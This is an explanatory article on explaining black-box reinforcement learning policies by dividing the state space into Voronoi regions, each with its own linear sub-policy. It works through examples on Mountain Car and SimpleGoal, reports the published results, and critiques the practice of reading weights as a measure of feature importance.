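# Explaining black-box reinforcement learning policies by dividing the state space into regions

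## What it means to explain a policy region by region

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent can meet. Today the policy is usually a neural network, and nobody can tell from the network's weights why, for example, a driving agent brakes in one situation and accelerates in another. Explainable reinforcement learning tries to make such policies understandable. One approach leaves the network unchanged, divides the situations into regions and gives each region a simple model, often a linear formula, that acts much as the network does there. If this works, a person can read the policy as a short list of regions, each with its own simple model.

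### A car in a valley

Mountain Car is a standard exercise that dates from 1990. A car starts at the bottom of a valley and has to reach the top of the right-hand hill, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up. It must first back up the left-hand slope, then gather speed on the way down.

Gymnasium's *Mountain Car Continuous*, the version in a public library of simulated tasks, describes the car at each moment by two numbers: its position x, between −1.2 and 0.6, and its velocity v, between −0.07 and 0.07. Such a list of numbers is a state, each number in it is a feature, and all possible states together form the state space, here a rectangle. The action is a force F between −1 (full throttle left) and 1 (full throttle right). At every step the simulator computes

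v(new) = v + 0.0015 F − 0.0025 cos(3x)

x(new) = x + v(new)

The engine can add at most 0.0015 to the car's velocity in one step, but gravity subtracts 0.0025 at x = 0, where the slope is steepest. The car therefore has to rock back and forth to build up speed.

Each step subtracts 0.1 F² from the reward, and reaching the goal at x = 0.45 adds 100. The return is the total reward over an episode, which ends at the goal or after 999 steps. A car that reaches the goal after 100 steps at full throttle gets a return of 90, a car that never applies any force gets 0, and a car that spends all 999 steps at full throttle without reaching the goal gets about −100. Many algorithms discount the sum by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, with γ a little below 1, so that early rewards count for more.

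A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a rule for the next state and a reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The car's state therefore includes its velocity, because position alone doesn't show whether the car is climbing or rolling back.

Two further functions measure how good a situation is. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) defines the value V(s) as the return to expect from state s if the agent follows its policy, and Q(s, a) as the return to expect if it first takes action a in s and then follows the policy. Suppose the car is nearing the top of the hill with barely enough speed. Full throttle has a Q close to 100, while braking has a lower Q because the car rolls back and loses reward making another swing. If a policy always picks the same action in the same state, V(s) equals Q(s, a)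 at the policy's own action, so the gap V(s) − Q(s, a) is the expected loss in return from taking action a once instead. Many training algorithms learn an estimate of Q alongside the policy. This estimate, called the critic, is usually a neural network too and has its own errors.

### Black boxes, local fits and surrogates

Much of the work on regions starts from policies trained with TD3, an algorithm for continuous actions that learns a policy and critics together. Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, trained a typical one to balance a pole on a cart. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units and one output, for a total of about 67,000 weights. Reading those weights would reveal little about how the policy behaves. Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2025), in *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized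 Linear Policies*, explain that a weight is informative only in relation to the weights of all the other layers, and that two networks with quite different weights can behave alike.

An explanation can cover one decision or the whole policy. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the best-known tool for explaining single decisions, which was designed for classifiers. To explain a model f at a point s, LIME generates many perturbed copies z of s and computes f(z) for each. It gives each copy a weight exp(−D(s, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between s and z, and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. LIME then fits the linear function g that minimises the weighted sum of (f(z) − g(z))², limiting g to a few features so that a person can understand it. (For text and images, g works on a simplified input, such as which words are present.) Applied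 to the car at one instant, LIME might show that the force rises with velocity and hardly depends on position.

This local explanation holds only near s. Ribeiro and colleagues state that a feature can matter locally but not globally, or the reverse. To give a wider view, they show the user a selection of representative local fits. The selection does not specify which fit applies to a new state, so it cannot be used to drive the car.

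A global explanation has to cover every state. Researchers usually build one by distillation. They record the states that the original policy (the teacher) visits and the actions it takes there, then train a simpler model (the surrogate) on those pairs. Saulières counts 34 published works that build a readable surrogate for a policy, and half of them use decision trees, which sort states by a chain of yes-or-no questions.

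### The partition problem

Write π for the teacher, so that π(s) is its action in state s. A partition method looks for regions R₁ to Rₘ that cover the state space without overlapping, and for simple models g₁ to gₘ, the sub-policies. It also needs a routing rule that decides which region a state belongs to: the nearest of several reference points in a Voronoi partition, or the questions along a branch in a tree. In a state s that belongs to region Rᵢ, the surrogate takes the action gᵢ(s). The aim is to make the average of

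‖π(s) − gᵢ(s)‖²

small over the states that matter, while keeping m small as well. With n features, a linear sub-policy computes each component of the action as

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ + b

and a reader can take the weights w as a rough guide to which features count in that region, provided the features have comparable scales.

It is hard to make an explanation both easy to read and faithful to the policy. A single region is easy to read but may imitate the policy badly, while a separate region for every recorded state imitates the record perfectly but explains nothing. In *ORCAID*, Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) try to minimise the error and the number of parameters together. In *Hierarchical Support Vector State Partitioning for Distilling Black Box Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Deproost, Asadi and Nowé (2026) instead require each sub-policy to behave closely enough to the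 teacher in its region, so someone has to choose a threshold. Either way, there is no uniquely right number of regions. The measured error also depends heavily on which states it is averaged over. If they are the states the teacher visits, an error in a part of the state space it rarely enters adds almost nothing to the average, however bad the action would be.

A teacher with a single feature shows why one simple model can fail. Let s run from −1 to 1 and let the teacher's action be |s|, which is 1 at both ends and 0 in the middle. If all values of s are equally common, the best single straight line is flat, at height ½. It is wrong by up to ½, with a mean squared error of 1/12. Its zero slope is a worse problem for an explanation, because a reader would conclude that s has no influence when the teacher responds to it everywhere. If we cut the range at zero, the line −s fits the left half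 exactly and the line s fits the right half exactly, but the description grows from two numbers to five (two slopes, two offsets and the position of the cut).

Most policies curve as well as bend, so adding regions reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. For the curve s² on the same range, doubling the number of equal pieces divides the mean squared error by 16. But halving every cell along every feature takes 4 times as many cells for the car and about 17 million times as many for a robot with 24 features. A practical method therefore has to divide the space unevenly. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) gives a reason to hope that this is enough, which is that a policy may need only simple functions over large parts of the space and more complexity elsewhere. A single model of fixed complexity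 is then too complex in some places and too simple in others. Wabartha and Pineau (2024), in *Piecewise Linear Parametrization of Policies*, make a similar case based on performance. The decisions of a single linear policy can be justified, but such a policy is too limited for hard tasks, so they argue for several linear pieces.

Each new region gives the reader more to take in. A linear sub-policy with n features and k action components contains k(n + 1) numbers, not counting those that describe the region's border. That is 3 numbers for the car and 100 for a robot with 24 features and four motors, so ten regions for the robot already mean a thousand numbers. This is far fewer than 67,000 but still hard to call readable. Ribeiro and colleagues warned early on that a linear model with hundreds of contributing features explains little, even when every weight can be inspected.

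### What a method has to know about the teacher

Many of these methods are called "model-agnostic", a term with two meanings. Ribeiro and colleagues use it to mean that a method treats the original model as a black box and so works on any model. Deproost and colleagues used it in 2025 to mean that any class of model with learnable parameters could serve as the sub-policy, with linear formulas only their first choice. A method can be agnostic about the sub-policy without being agnostic about the teacher. For example, Deproost and colleagues call the critic-driven version of 2026 model-agnostic, but it cannot run without the teacher's critic.

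It is more informative to ask what access a method requires, and the possibilities form a rough ladder.

At the lowest level of access, the analyst has only a file of recorded states and actions. This is enough for plain distillation, and it may be all that is available if the controller runs in a machine that outsiders may not touch. At the next level, the analyst can give the teacher chosen states and observe its actions. LIME depends on this, as does the method of Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, who group the recorded states into clusters, add random noise to the cluster centres and query the teacher for its action at each resulting point.

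The third rung is the environment itself, real or simulated, where the analyst can run the teacher or the surrogate. An analyst who can also query the teacher can use DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"). *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) introduced this procedure. The surrogate chooses the actions, the teacher labels each state the surrogate reached with the action the teacher would have taken there, and the surrogate trains again on the old and new data together.

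The next level of access is the critic, which lets the analyst estimate how much a deviation reduces the expected return, as well as how large the deviation is. A person who receives only the finished controller may well not have the critic, since the controller runs without it. The highest level is access to the network's weights.

The order is not strict. For example, the support vector method of Deproost, Asadi and Nowé skips a step because it builds its regions from recorded pairs and the critic, without running anything further in the environment.

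### Fidelity and return

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's actions match the teacher's on the same states. With discrete actions, it is the percentage of states in which the two policies choose the same action, as *ReShap* (2026) defines it. Continuous actions can't be expected to match exactly, so Lopez-Miguel and colleagues report the mean squared difference, where lower is better. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the word differently, to mean how far an agent's performance falls once someone removes the features that an explanation marks as critical.

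Return, unlike fidelity, measures how well the surrogate performs the task when it acts alone. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists performance and fidelity as separate criteria. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues divide the surrogate's return by the teacher's and aim for a ratio near 1. This works when returns are positive, but when they are negative, a ratio above 1 means the surrogate did worse. For example, if a task subtracts one point per step, a surrogate with a return of −120 and a teacher with −100 give a ratio of 1.2 because the surrogate took 20 more steps.

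High fidelity does not guarantee a high return, because small errors can compound. Suppose the surrogate errs with probability ε in the states that the teacher visits. Its first error may carry the agent into a state that the recordings do not cover, where the surrogate may err again at every remaining step. Such a run of errors can start at any of the T steps and last up to T steps, so if each error lowers the return by at most 1, the surrogate's return can fall short of the teacher's by as much as T²ε. For T = 200 and ε = 0.001, that is 40, compared with 0.2 if errors did not compound. Ross and colleagues point to problems in which the shortfall grows with the square of T. In the valley, slightly too little force near the top makes the car roll backwards through combinations of position and speed that the teacher never visited.

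DAgger improves the guarantee to roughly uTε, where ε is now the error in the states that the surrogate reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can reduce the return if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. This makes u the largest value of the same gap between V and Q. If the teacher can recover quickly from any wrong action, u is small and the errors add up without compounding.

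Continuous actions can make matters worse. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed systems in which the error of a smooth, deterministic imitator that learns from recordings alone grows exponentially with the length of the episode, even though the systems damp disturbances on their own and the expert is also smooth. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes that the problem appears milder with discrete states and actions. A surrogate made of regions usually jumps at the borders, so it is not smooth and the theorem does not strictly apply to it. But a second result of Simchowitz and colleagues does apply: if the system may be unstable, no method confined to recordings can rule out exponential growth. Both results concern worst cases. Simchowitz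 and colleagues also prove that plain imitation keeps the errors in check when the recorded behaviour is spread widely enough over the state space, which is an argument for adding noise, as Lopez-Miguel and colleagues do.

A surrogate can also perform well while often disagreeing with the teacher. Where V and Q hardly differ, choosing a different action loses almost no return, and the surrogate may even find a better way to do the task. That is welcome in a controller, but the surrogate fails as an explanation because its formulas describe a policy other than the teacher's.

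### The test tasks

Five small simulated tasks recur in the experiments. They differ above all in size.

| Task | Features in the state | Action | Numbers in one linear sub-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleGoal | 2 | 2 continuous | 6 |
| MountainCar | 2 | 1 continuous, or 3 discrete choices | 3 (continuous version) |
| CartPole | 4 | 2 discrete choices | – |
| LunarLander | 8 | 2 continuous, or 4 discrete choices | 18 (continuous version) |
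| BipedalWalker | 24 | 4 continuous | 100 |

SimpleGoal is the only one of the five environments from outside the Gymnasium library. As Deproost and colleagues describe it, the agent is a point in a 1-by-1 square and moves by up to 0.1 in each direction per step. It has to reach the corner where both coordinates are below 0.1 and avoid a square pit in the middle, between 0.4 and 0.6 on both axes. The reward at each step is ten times the progress towards the goal. Reaching the goal adds 10, while falling into the pit subtracts 10 and ends the episode. Episodes last at most 50 steps.

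Gymnasium's *Mountain Car* is a second version of the valley task, with only three actions: push left, push right or do nothing. The reward is −1 per step for at most 200 steps, so returns are negative. The flag is slightly further along than in the first version, at position 0.5.

In Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, a pole stands on a cart, and the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent earns one point per step, up to 500, and the episode ends early if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre.

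In Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, the agent must land softly on a pad. The state has eight features: two coordinates, two velocities, an angle, an angular velocity, and two binary features that indicate whether each leg touches the ground. The agent gains reward for approaching the pad, slowing down and staying level, and loses reward for using fuel. A safe landing adds 100 points and a crash subtracts 100. A score of 200 counts as solving the task.

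Gymnasium's *Bipedal Walker* is the hardest of the five. A two-legged robot with a motor at each hip and knee has to cross slightly uneven ground. The 24 features include the robot's joint angles and speeds, foot contacts and ten laser distance readings, but not its position along the course. The robot earns a little over 300 points for walking to the far end and loses 100 for falling. The task counts as solved at 300 points within 1,600 steps.

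## Voronoi State Partitioning: splitting where imitation fails

Voronoi State Partitioning, a 2025 method by Deproost and colleagues, assigns each state to the nearest of several reference points. It starts with one linear formula for the whole state space and adds another wherever the existing formulas imitate the teacher badly. An analyst needs the environment and query access to the teacher, but not the critic or the network's weights.

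### Cells around codewords

Take a finite list of points c₁ to cₘ in the state space, the codewords. The Voronoi cell of a codeword contains every state that is at least as close to it as to any other codeword:

Rᵢ = { s : ‖s − cᵢ‖ ≤ ‖s − cⱼ‖ for every j ≠ i }

The cells cover the whole space and overlap only at their borders, where two codewords are equally near. The vocabulary comes from data compression, where a compressor can replace each long vector with the number of its nearest codeword. This technique is called Voronoi or nearest-neighbour quantization. A partition method uses that number to select a formula, so it needs only the list of codewords to route a state, not an explicit description of the borders.

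The shape of the cells depends on how distance is measured. Deproost and colleagues use Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences in each feature, so two states that differ by 0.1 in x and 0.2 in y are 0.3 apart. In two dimensions, ordinary straight-line distance makes the border between two cells a straight line halfway between the codewords. With Manhattan distance the border usually bends, with a diagonal stretch in the middle and a stretch parallel to one of the axes at either end.

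Dividing the state space into regions is an older idea than deep reinforcement learning. Early algorithms stored their estimates in a table, which works only for a finite number of states, so a continuous space had to be divided into cells before an agent could learn in it. *Adaptive Vector Quantization for Reinforcement Learning* (Lau, Mak and Lee, 2002) proposed that the agent place the cells itself as it explores, guided by its current estimate of each action's value. *Adaptive state space partitioning for reinforcement learning* (Lee and Lau, 2004) presented a version called TD-AVQ and tried it on simulated robot motion-planning problems. "TD" stands for temporal-difference learning, which corrects the value estimate for one state using the estimate for the next, and "AVQ" stands for adaptive vector quantization.

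As Deproost and colleagues describe it, TD-AVQ opens a new cell when the accumulated reward passes a threshold, provided the cell would not be too small, and gives the cell a single discrete action. From time to time it removes a codeword whose neighbours have similar action values. The 2025 method keeps the cells, the minimum distance and the merging. But it imitates a finished teacher instead of learning the task, it puts a linear formula in each cell instead of one action, and it splits a cell because of imitation error, not reward. (In 2026 the same researchers brought value back, using the teacher's critic to decide where to split.)

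### The loop

The loop begins with one codeword, the first state it observes, and one linear formula with arbitrary weights. In every round the teacher plays a full episode. The region of the nearest codeword stores each state the teacher visits, together with the teacher's action. Gradient descent then adjusts each formula to reduce its mean squared error on the pairs in its region. Deproost and colleagues want the formulas to overfit these pairs, because unfamiliar behaviour is supposed to get its own region.

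Every 20 rounds on SimpleGoal, and every 50 on the continuous version of Mountain Car, the loop looks for regions to split. It goes back through the latest episode and computes the squared difference between the teacher's action and the surrogate's at each state. It keeps a running mean of these errors, which restarts whenever the episode crosses into another region. Suppose three successive states in one region give squared errors of 0.00002, 0.00005 and 0.0004. The running mean rises from 0.00002 to 0.000035 and then to about 0.00016, which exceeds the SimpleGoal limit of 0.0001. If the third state is also more than 0.3 from its codeword, it becomes a new codeword, with a new formula that starts from random weights. The new formula takes over the area around that state, while the old one keeps the part of the region where it worked. Because the new region takes space from its neighbours,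 the loop also deletes their recorded pairs.

Merging undoes unnecessary splits. Every 100 rounds, the loop compares each region's formula with that of each neighbour, weight by weight. If the largest difference between two neighbours is below a threshold (0.5 on SimpleGoal, 0.3 on Mountain Car), the loop deletes one of the two regions and its codeword.

Towards the end, the regions freeze and only the formulas are still trained, so that a region created late still gets a trained formula. The text and the pseudocode differ on when this happens. With the SimpleGoal settings of 5,000 rounds and a freeze parameter of 1,000, the text implies that regions can change until round 4,000, but the pseudocode stops all splitting and merging at round 1,000.

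A limit of 0.0001 on the mean squared error corresponds to a typical error of 0.01 for actions between −1 and 1, which a linear formula will rarely achieve over a large region of a curved policy. The minimum distance therefore probably affects the number of regions more than the error limit does. The published surrogate for SimpleGoal supports this. All but one pair of its 13 codewords are at least 0.3 apart, and there is room for another only in narrow strips along the edges of the square. Deproost and colleagues remark that the regions look almost uniformly distributed, as one would expect if the loop kept splitting until the space was full.

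The surrogate never acts in the environment while the loop runs. All training states come from the teacher's episodes, without the correction that DAgger provides.

### Following the formulas by hand

The published SimpleGoal surrogate is small enough to run with a pocket calculator. Put the agent at (0.85, 0.60), to the right of the pit. The nearest codeword is (0.891, 0.628), at a Manhattan distance of 0.041 + 0.028 = 0.069, while the next nearest, (0.826, 0.460), is 0.164 away. The formulas of the nearest region are

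a₁ = −0.148x − 0.021y − 0.055

a₂ = −0.420x + 0.231y − 1.095

and they give about −0.19 and −1.31. Actions can't go below −1, so the second value becomes −1. The environment multiplies both by 0.1, and the agent moves to about (0.831, 0.500): slightly to the left and as far down as one step allows.

This step takes the agent into the region of (0.826, 0.460), whose formulas also send it down. The surrogate continues to steer the agent down the right side of the pit, then left underneath it, and the agent reaches the goal in the bottom left corner after 12 steps. Each decision is easy to check, and a reader could explain it in one sentence, such as "to the right of the pit, go down".

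The same table shows how the surrogate fails. From (0.50, 0.65), just above the pit, the nearest codeword is (0.425, 0.568), and its formulas give roughly −0.06 and −1.47. The agent therefore moves almost straight down, into the pit at (0.494, 0.550). The same formulas also send the agent straight down from (0.35, 0.55), to the left of the pit, but there that is the way to the goal. The formulas are linear, so they can't change sharply enough between the two places to send the agent sideways in one and down in the other. The codeword itself lies inside the pit. Codewords are states from the teacher's episodes, so at least one of those episodes must have begun or ended there.

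### Results

Both teachers were TD3 policies. Deproost and colleagues trained the SimpleGoal teacher for 500,000 steps and downloaded the Mountain Car teacher from a public collection. Because the result of distillation depends on chance, they distilled the SimpleGoal teacher 85 times and the Mountain Car teacher 40 times. They then ran each surrogate for 1,000 episodes from random starting states and compared its returns with those from 1,000 episodes of its teacher.

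| | SimpleGoal | Mountain Car (continuous) |
|---|---|---|
| Distillations | 85 | 40 |
| Regions in the published surrogate | 13 | 32 |
| Teacher: mean return (standard deviation) | 16.60 (3.12) | 93.48 (0.08) |
| Surrogates: mean return (standard deviation) | 12.66 (8.44) | 93.53 (1.35) |
| Teacher: lowest return | −10.00 | 93.36 |
| Surrogates: lowest return | −11.79 | 71.05 |

The numbers of regions belong to single surrogates, the best ones, and are not averages over all the distillations.

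On SimpleGoal, the surrogates' mean return was about a quarter lower than the teacher's, mostly because some episodes failed outright. About 13% of their episodes were outliers with a mean return of −8.04, the return an agent gets when it makes a little progress and then falls into the pit. The remaining episodes averaged about 16, not far below the teacher. Only 24 of the teacher's 1,000 episodes were outliers, and these averaged 8.37, so hardly any can have been falls.

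Deproost and colleagues suggest that the surrogate needs more regions near the pit, or more complex sub-policies there. Adding regions is difficult with their settings, because the pit is 0.2 wide and new codewords must be at least 0.3 away from existing ones. A smaller minimum distance would allow more regions around the pit, but also everywhere else, as long as the error limit is so strict that almost any region exceeds it. The method treats an error of 0.1 the same everywhere, although it can lose the agent 10 points next to the pit and has almost no effect on the score in an open corner.

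On Mountain Car, the surrogates did as well as the teacher. Their mean return was only 0.05 higher, and a single step at full throttle lowers the return by 0.1. The return is positive only if the car reaches the goal, and the surrogates' lowest return was 71.05, so they succeeded in all 40,000 episodes. But they were less consistent than the teacher. In nearly 6% of the episodes, their return fell below the normal range, to an average of 90.1.

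The Mountain Car results are inconsistent. The text reports a higher median return for the surrogates than for the teacher, but the appendix gives both the same median, 93.476, and the same quartiles to three decimal places. The text is probably right. Without the outliers, whose number and mean returns the text also gives, the surrogates' episodes must have averaged about 93.73. That is impossible if three quarters of all episodes returned 93.548 or less, as the appendix reports. Someone most likely copied the teacher's figures into the surrogates' column, and the surrogates' true median was probably close to 93.7, which is still only a tiny advantage over the teacher.

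All these figures measure return. Deproost and colleagues compare the surrogate's actions with the teacher's only in plots, and on Mountain Car the plots differ visibly. The surrogate pushes left in a much smaller part of the state space than the teacher does, and it switches from left to right more abruptly. These differences evidently lower the return only slightly on the car's usual path, but someone who used the formulas to predict what the teacher would do after an unusual disturbance could get a wrong answer.

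### Do the weights show what matters?

Deproost and colleagues base the case for linear sub-policies on their weights, which they take to indicate how important each feature is for the action. The published Mountain Car surrogate makes it possible to test this. Its largest weight, 3.004, belongs to velocity, in the region around position −0.592 and velocity 0:

F = −0.375x + 3.004v − 1.205

The weight on velocity is eight times the weight on position, but velocity never exceeds 0.07, so its term can add at most 0.21 to a force that ranges from −1 to 1.

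Statisticians know this problem well. Rousseeuw (2024), in *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot*, gives the example of a formula that predicts a car's horsepower from its top speed in miles per hour, its length in metres and its engine size in cubic centimetres. The largest coefficient does not identify the most influential input, because each coefficient depends on the unit of its input. If the length were in millimetres, its coefficient would be a thousand times smaller and every prediction would stay the same. Rousseeuw's remedy is to look at the terms instead of the coefficients. For feature j with weight wⱼ and mean value s̄ⱼ, the term is

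fⱼ = wⱼ(sⱼ − s̄ⱼ)

All the terms are in the unit of the output, and the standard deviation of each one measures how much that feature moves the prediction. It equals the absolute value of the weight times the standard deviation of the feature. *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a page in the documentation of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, recommends correcting coefficients this way. In its example, a linear model of wages, union membership has the largest raw coefficient, but after the correction, age, experience and education influence the model most.

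The correction requires a set of states over which to measure the spread, and for a regional formula the choice of states changes which feature comes first. Across the whole state space, the position term in the formula above can vary by 0.68 and the velocity term by 0.42, so position comes first. Inside the region, velocity comes first. Along the lines through its codeword, the region spans only about 0.08 in position and 0.04 in velocity, so the position term varies by about 0.03 and the velocity term by about 0.11. But neither feature changes the force much there, since it stays between −1 and about −0.92 along both lines. The formula amounts to pushing left almost as hard as possible, which a reader can't tell from the two weights.

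Most of the other formulas are similar. At their own codewords, 26 of the 32 give a throttle within 0.05 of full, 18 to the right and eight to the left. Among the 18 that push right, the weight of position ranges from −1.30 to 0.01. If these weights measured importance, position would matter a great deal in some of these regions and not at all in others, although the car does the same thing in all of them. If the teacher's action hardly changes within a region, many combinations of weights and offset fit it almost equally well, and the random starting weights may well determine which one training produces.

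Correlated features add to the uncertainty. In scikit-learn's wage example, age and experience rise together, and their coefficients vary so much between samples that when one is positive, the other is negative. The car probably has the same problem on a small scale. It takes much the same path through a given region each time, so its position and velocity change together there, and their effects are hard to separate in the training data.

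The merging rule has the same problems because it compares weights. The formulas for the neighbouring regions around (−0.568, 0.038) and (−0.604, 0.030) both push right at full throttle, and their outputs differ by about 0.02 halfway between the two codewords. But their position weights, −0.707 and −0.281, differ by more than the threshold of 0.3, so the loop keeps both regions. A rule that compared the two formulas' actions on the recorded states would have merged them.

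Velocity is decisive for this policy, mainly because it helps determine which region's formula applies. At position −0.5, a car moving right at 0.04 belongs to the region around (−0.510, 0.040), where the force is 0.94. A car at the same position moving left at 0.02 belongs to the region around (−0.481, −0.015), where the force is −1. The velocity terms in the two formulas contribute only 0.04 and −0.02, so nearly all of the change in force comes from switching formulas, which a list of weights doesn't show.

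A simple rule summarises the direction of the force without the formulas. The force is to the right if the car is moving right or is further left than about −0.77, and to the left otherwise. This rule gives the correct direction at all 32 codewords, but it may be wrong at states in between and doesn't specify how hard to push, so it can't replace the surrogate as a controller. It is still a more informative explanation than the table's 160 numbers (three parameters and two coordinates for each region), from which a reader could find the rule only by evaluating every formula. It also describes the familiar strategy of rocking back and forth.

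Deproost and colleagues also report much larger velocity weights on the same task, 30 and 40, in a surrogate from the critic-driven method of 2026. At a velocity of 0.07, these would add 2.1 and 2.8 to the force, more than the entire range of the action, so velocity can matter within the formula in those regions as well. Distinguishing the two cases requires multiplying the weights by the range of the feature. The researchers have continued to treat weights as a measure of importance, and they leave a study with human users to future work in their support vector paper, also from 2026.

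### Borders and higher dimensions

Deproost and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the thresholds ad hoc, and they expect a more careful search to cover the state space better. They also consider the regions hard to interpret. A codeword gives a region's location, but the region's extent depends on the surrounding codewords, so describing one region requires mentioning its neighbours. To find out why the agent at (0.85, 0.60) used one formula and not another, a reader has to compare that state's distances to the codewords, and learns only which codeword was nearest rather than a condition such as "to the right of the pit".

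Distances, like weights, depend on units. The published codewords for Mountain Car are in the original units, and Manhattan distance adds the difference in position to the difference in velocity. The full range of velocities, from −0.07 to 0.07, therefore adds only as much distance as a shift of 0.14 in position, which is 8% of the track. An analyst could rescale the features first, but the regions would then depend on how the analyst chose to weight velocity against position.

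Both tasks in the 2025 experiments have only two features, and Deproost and colleagues expect trouble with more. They find the nearest codeword with a kd-tree, a data structure that avoids comparing a state with every codeword, but its advantage disappears as the number of features grows. This hardly matters with a few dozen regions, since a computer can check them all. A more serious problem is that being the nearest codeword means less when there are many features.

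This is because distances between points vary less, relative to their mean, as the number of features grows. The Manhattan distance between two random points in an n-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 is a sum of n independent differences, each with mean 1/3 and variance 1/18, so the distance has mean n/3 and standard deviation √(n/18). With two features, as in SimpleGoal, the mean is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.33, or 50% of the mean. With 24 features, as in BipedalWalker, the mean is 8 and the standard deviation is 1.15, or 14% of the mean. Most points are then roughly equally far apart, so small differences in features irrelevant to the decision can determine which codeword is nearest.

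In the calculation above, the absolute spread of the distances grows, with the standard deviation rising from 0.33 to 1.15, but the distances themselves grow faster. *What is the nearest neighbor in high dimensional spaces?* stresses that, under an earlier theorem, the gap between the nearest and farthest points need not approach zero as dimensions increase, but it grows more slowly than the distance to the nearest point. The effect also depends on the data. Random points fill the whole cube, whereas a walking robot's joints move in a coordinated cycle, so the states it visits probably occupy a much smaller part of the space, where the nearest point may still be meaningfully closer than the others. The 2025 experiments can't show whether that is enough for nearest-codeword routing to work on such a robot.

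For a future version, Deproost and colleagues propose defining regions along the axes of the state space, as decision trees and other rule-based models do. Each border would then be a readable condition on one feature, such as "velocity above zero".

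## Critic-driven Voronoi partitioning: splitting where value is low

In 2025, Deproost and colleagues added a new region wherever a formula's imitation error exceeded a fixed limit. Their May 2026 version keeps the Voronoi cells and linear formulas but uses the teacher's critic to decide where to add the next region. They reason that where the predicted return is low, the current formula is too simple to capture what the teacher does. An analyst needs the critic and recorded states and actions to build the regions.

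### From recorded episodes to new codewords

The teacher first plays 100 episodes, and these recordings are the only training data, whereas in 2025 the teacher played a new episode in every round. The method starts with one region and repeats the same steps each round. The maximum number of rounds ranges from 10 on SimpleGoal to 100 on BipedalWalker.

In each round, the method first assigns every recorded state to the region of its nearest codeword and uses gradient descent to fit each region's formula to the teacher's actions there. It then looks for states to split off among those further than a minimum distance from their codeword. For each such state s, it computes g(s), the action that the region's formula gives, and the critic estimates Q(s, g(s)), the expected return from that action. The method keeps the candidates with the lowest estimates.

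The remaining candidates may lie in several separate places, so the method groups them with k-means. This algorithm starts with k centres, then alternates between assigning each state to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of its states, until the centres stop moving. The final centres become the new codewords. A codeword can therefore be a point the teacher never visited, whereas in the 2025 method every codeword was a recorded state.

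Someone or something has to choose k, and here the silhouette score does it. For one state, let a be its mean distance to the other states in its cluster, and b its mean distance to the states in the nearest other cluster. The state's score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

which is close to 1 if the state sits well inside its own cluster and negative if it is closer to another. The score of a clustering is the mean over all states. Suppose four candidates lie on a line at 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. Two clusters of two score 0.86. Splitting the right-hand pair lowers the score to 0.42, because a state alone in its cluster counts as 0 by convention. Two clusters win, and the new codewords go to 0.15 and 0.85.

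In each round, a region can gain at most one to three codewords, depending on the task, and the whole partition can gain at most three to ten. On BipedalWalker the cap is one per region, so the silhouette score, which is undefined for a single cluster, probably played no part there. The loop ends when the number of regions stops changing or the rounds run out. A new region's formula is trained only in the following round, so the last round must not add regions.

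The caps probably have little effect on the final number of regions. On BipedalWalker they would allow nearly a thousand after 100 rounds, but the runs ended with about 117. The minimum distance matters more. On SimpleGoal, a minimum of 0.3 produced nine regions and a minimum of 0.6 only three, which meet at a point inside the pit. In the two upper regions the agent goes around the pit counterclockwise, and in the lower one it goes clockwise. This description is short enough to remember, but the number of regions depends on the minimum distance, which Deproost and colleagues chose by hand, like all the other settings.

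### Critic against chance

Deproost and colleagues trained a TD3 teacher for each of four tasks and ran the method 20 times per task, each time with fresh recordings. As a control, they did 20 runs of a variant that chooses new codewords at random. The numbers after ± are presumably standard deviations across runs.

| Task | Teacher's return | Return, critic placement | Return, random placement | Regions, critic | Regions, random |
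|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleGoal | 15.2 ± 0.13 | 13.5 ± 1.79 | 13.4 ± 1.22 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| Mountain Car (continuous) | 93.7 ± 0.02 | 90.8 ± 1.10 | 91.9 ± 0.93 | 5.8 | 14.4 |
| LunarLander (continuous) | 161.8 ± 8.28 | 154.8 ± 24.91 | 160.8 ± 12.04 | 55.9 | 152.0 |
| BipedalWalker | 313.0 ± 4.14 | 226.0 ± 39.41 | 195.1 ± 21.96 | 116.7 | 363.8 |

On the first three tasks, the critic does not improve the return. Critic-driven and random placement tie on SimpleGoal. On LunarLander, random placement scores 6 points higher, but with 20 runs each, that difference is about one standard error and may be chance. On Mountain Car, random placement leads by 1.1 points. This difference is more than three standard errors, so it is probably real, but it equals the penalty for only 11 steps at full throttle. Matching the LunarLander teacher is a modest achievement, because the teacher's average return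 is well short of the 200 points that Gymnasium counts as a solution.

The critic-driven version uses fewer regions than random placement, which uses 1.8 times as many on SimpleGoal and 2.5 to 3.1 times as many on the other tasks.

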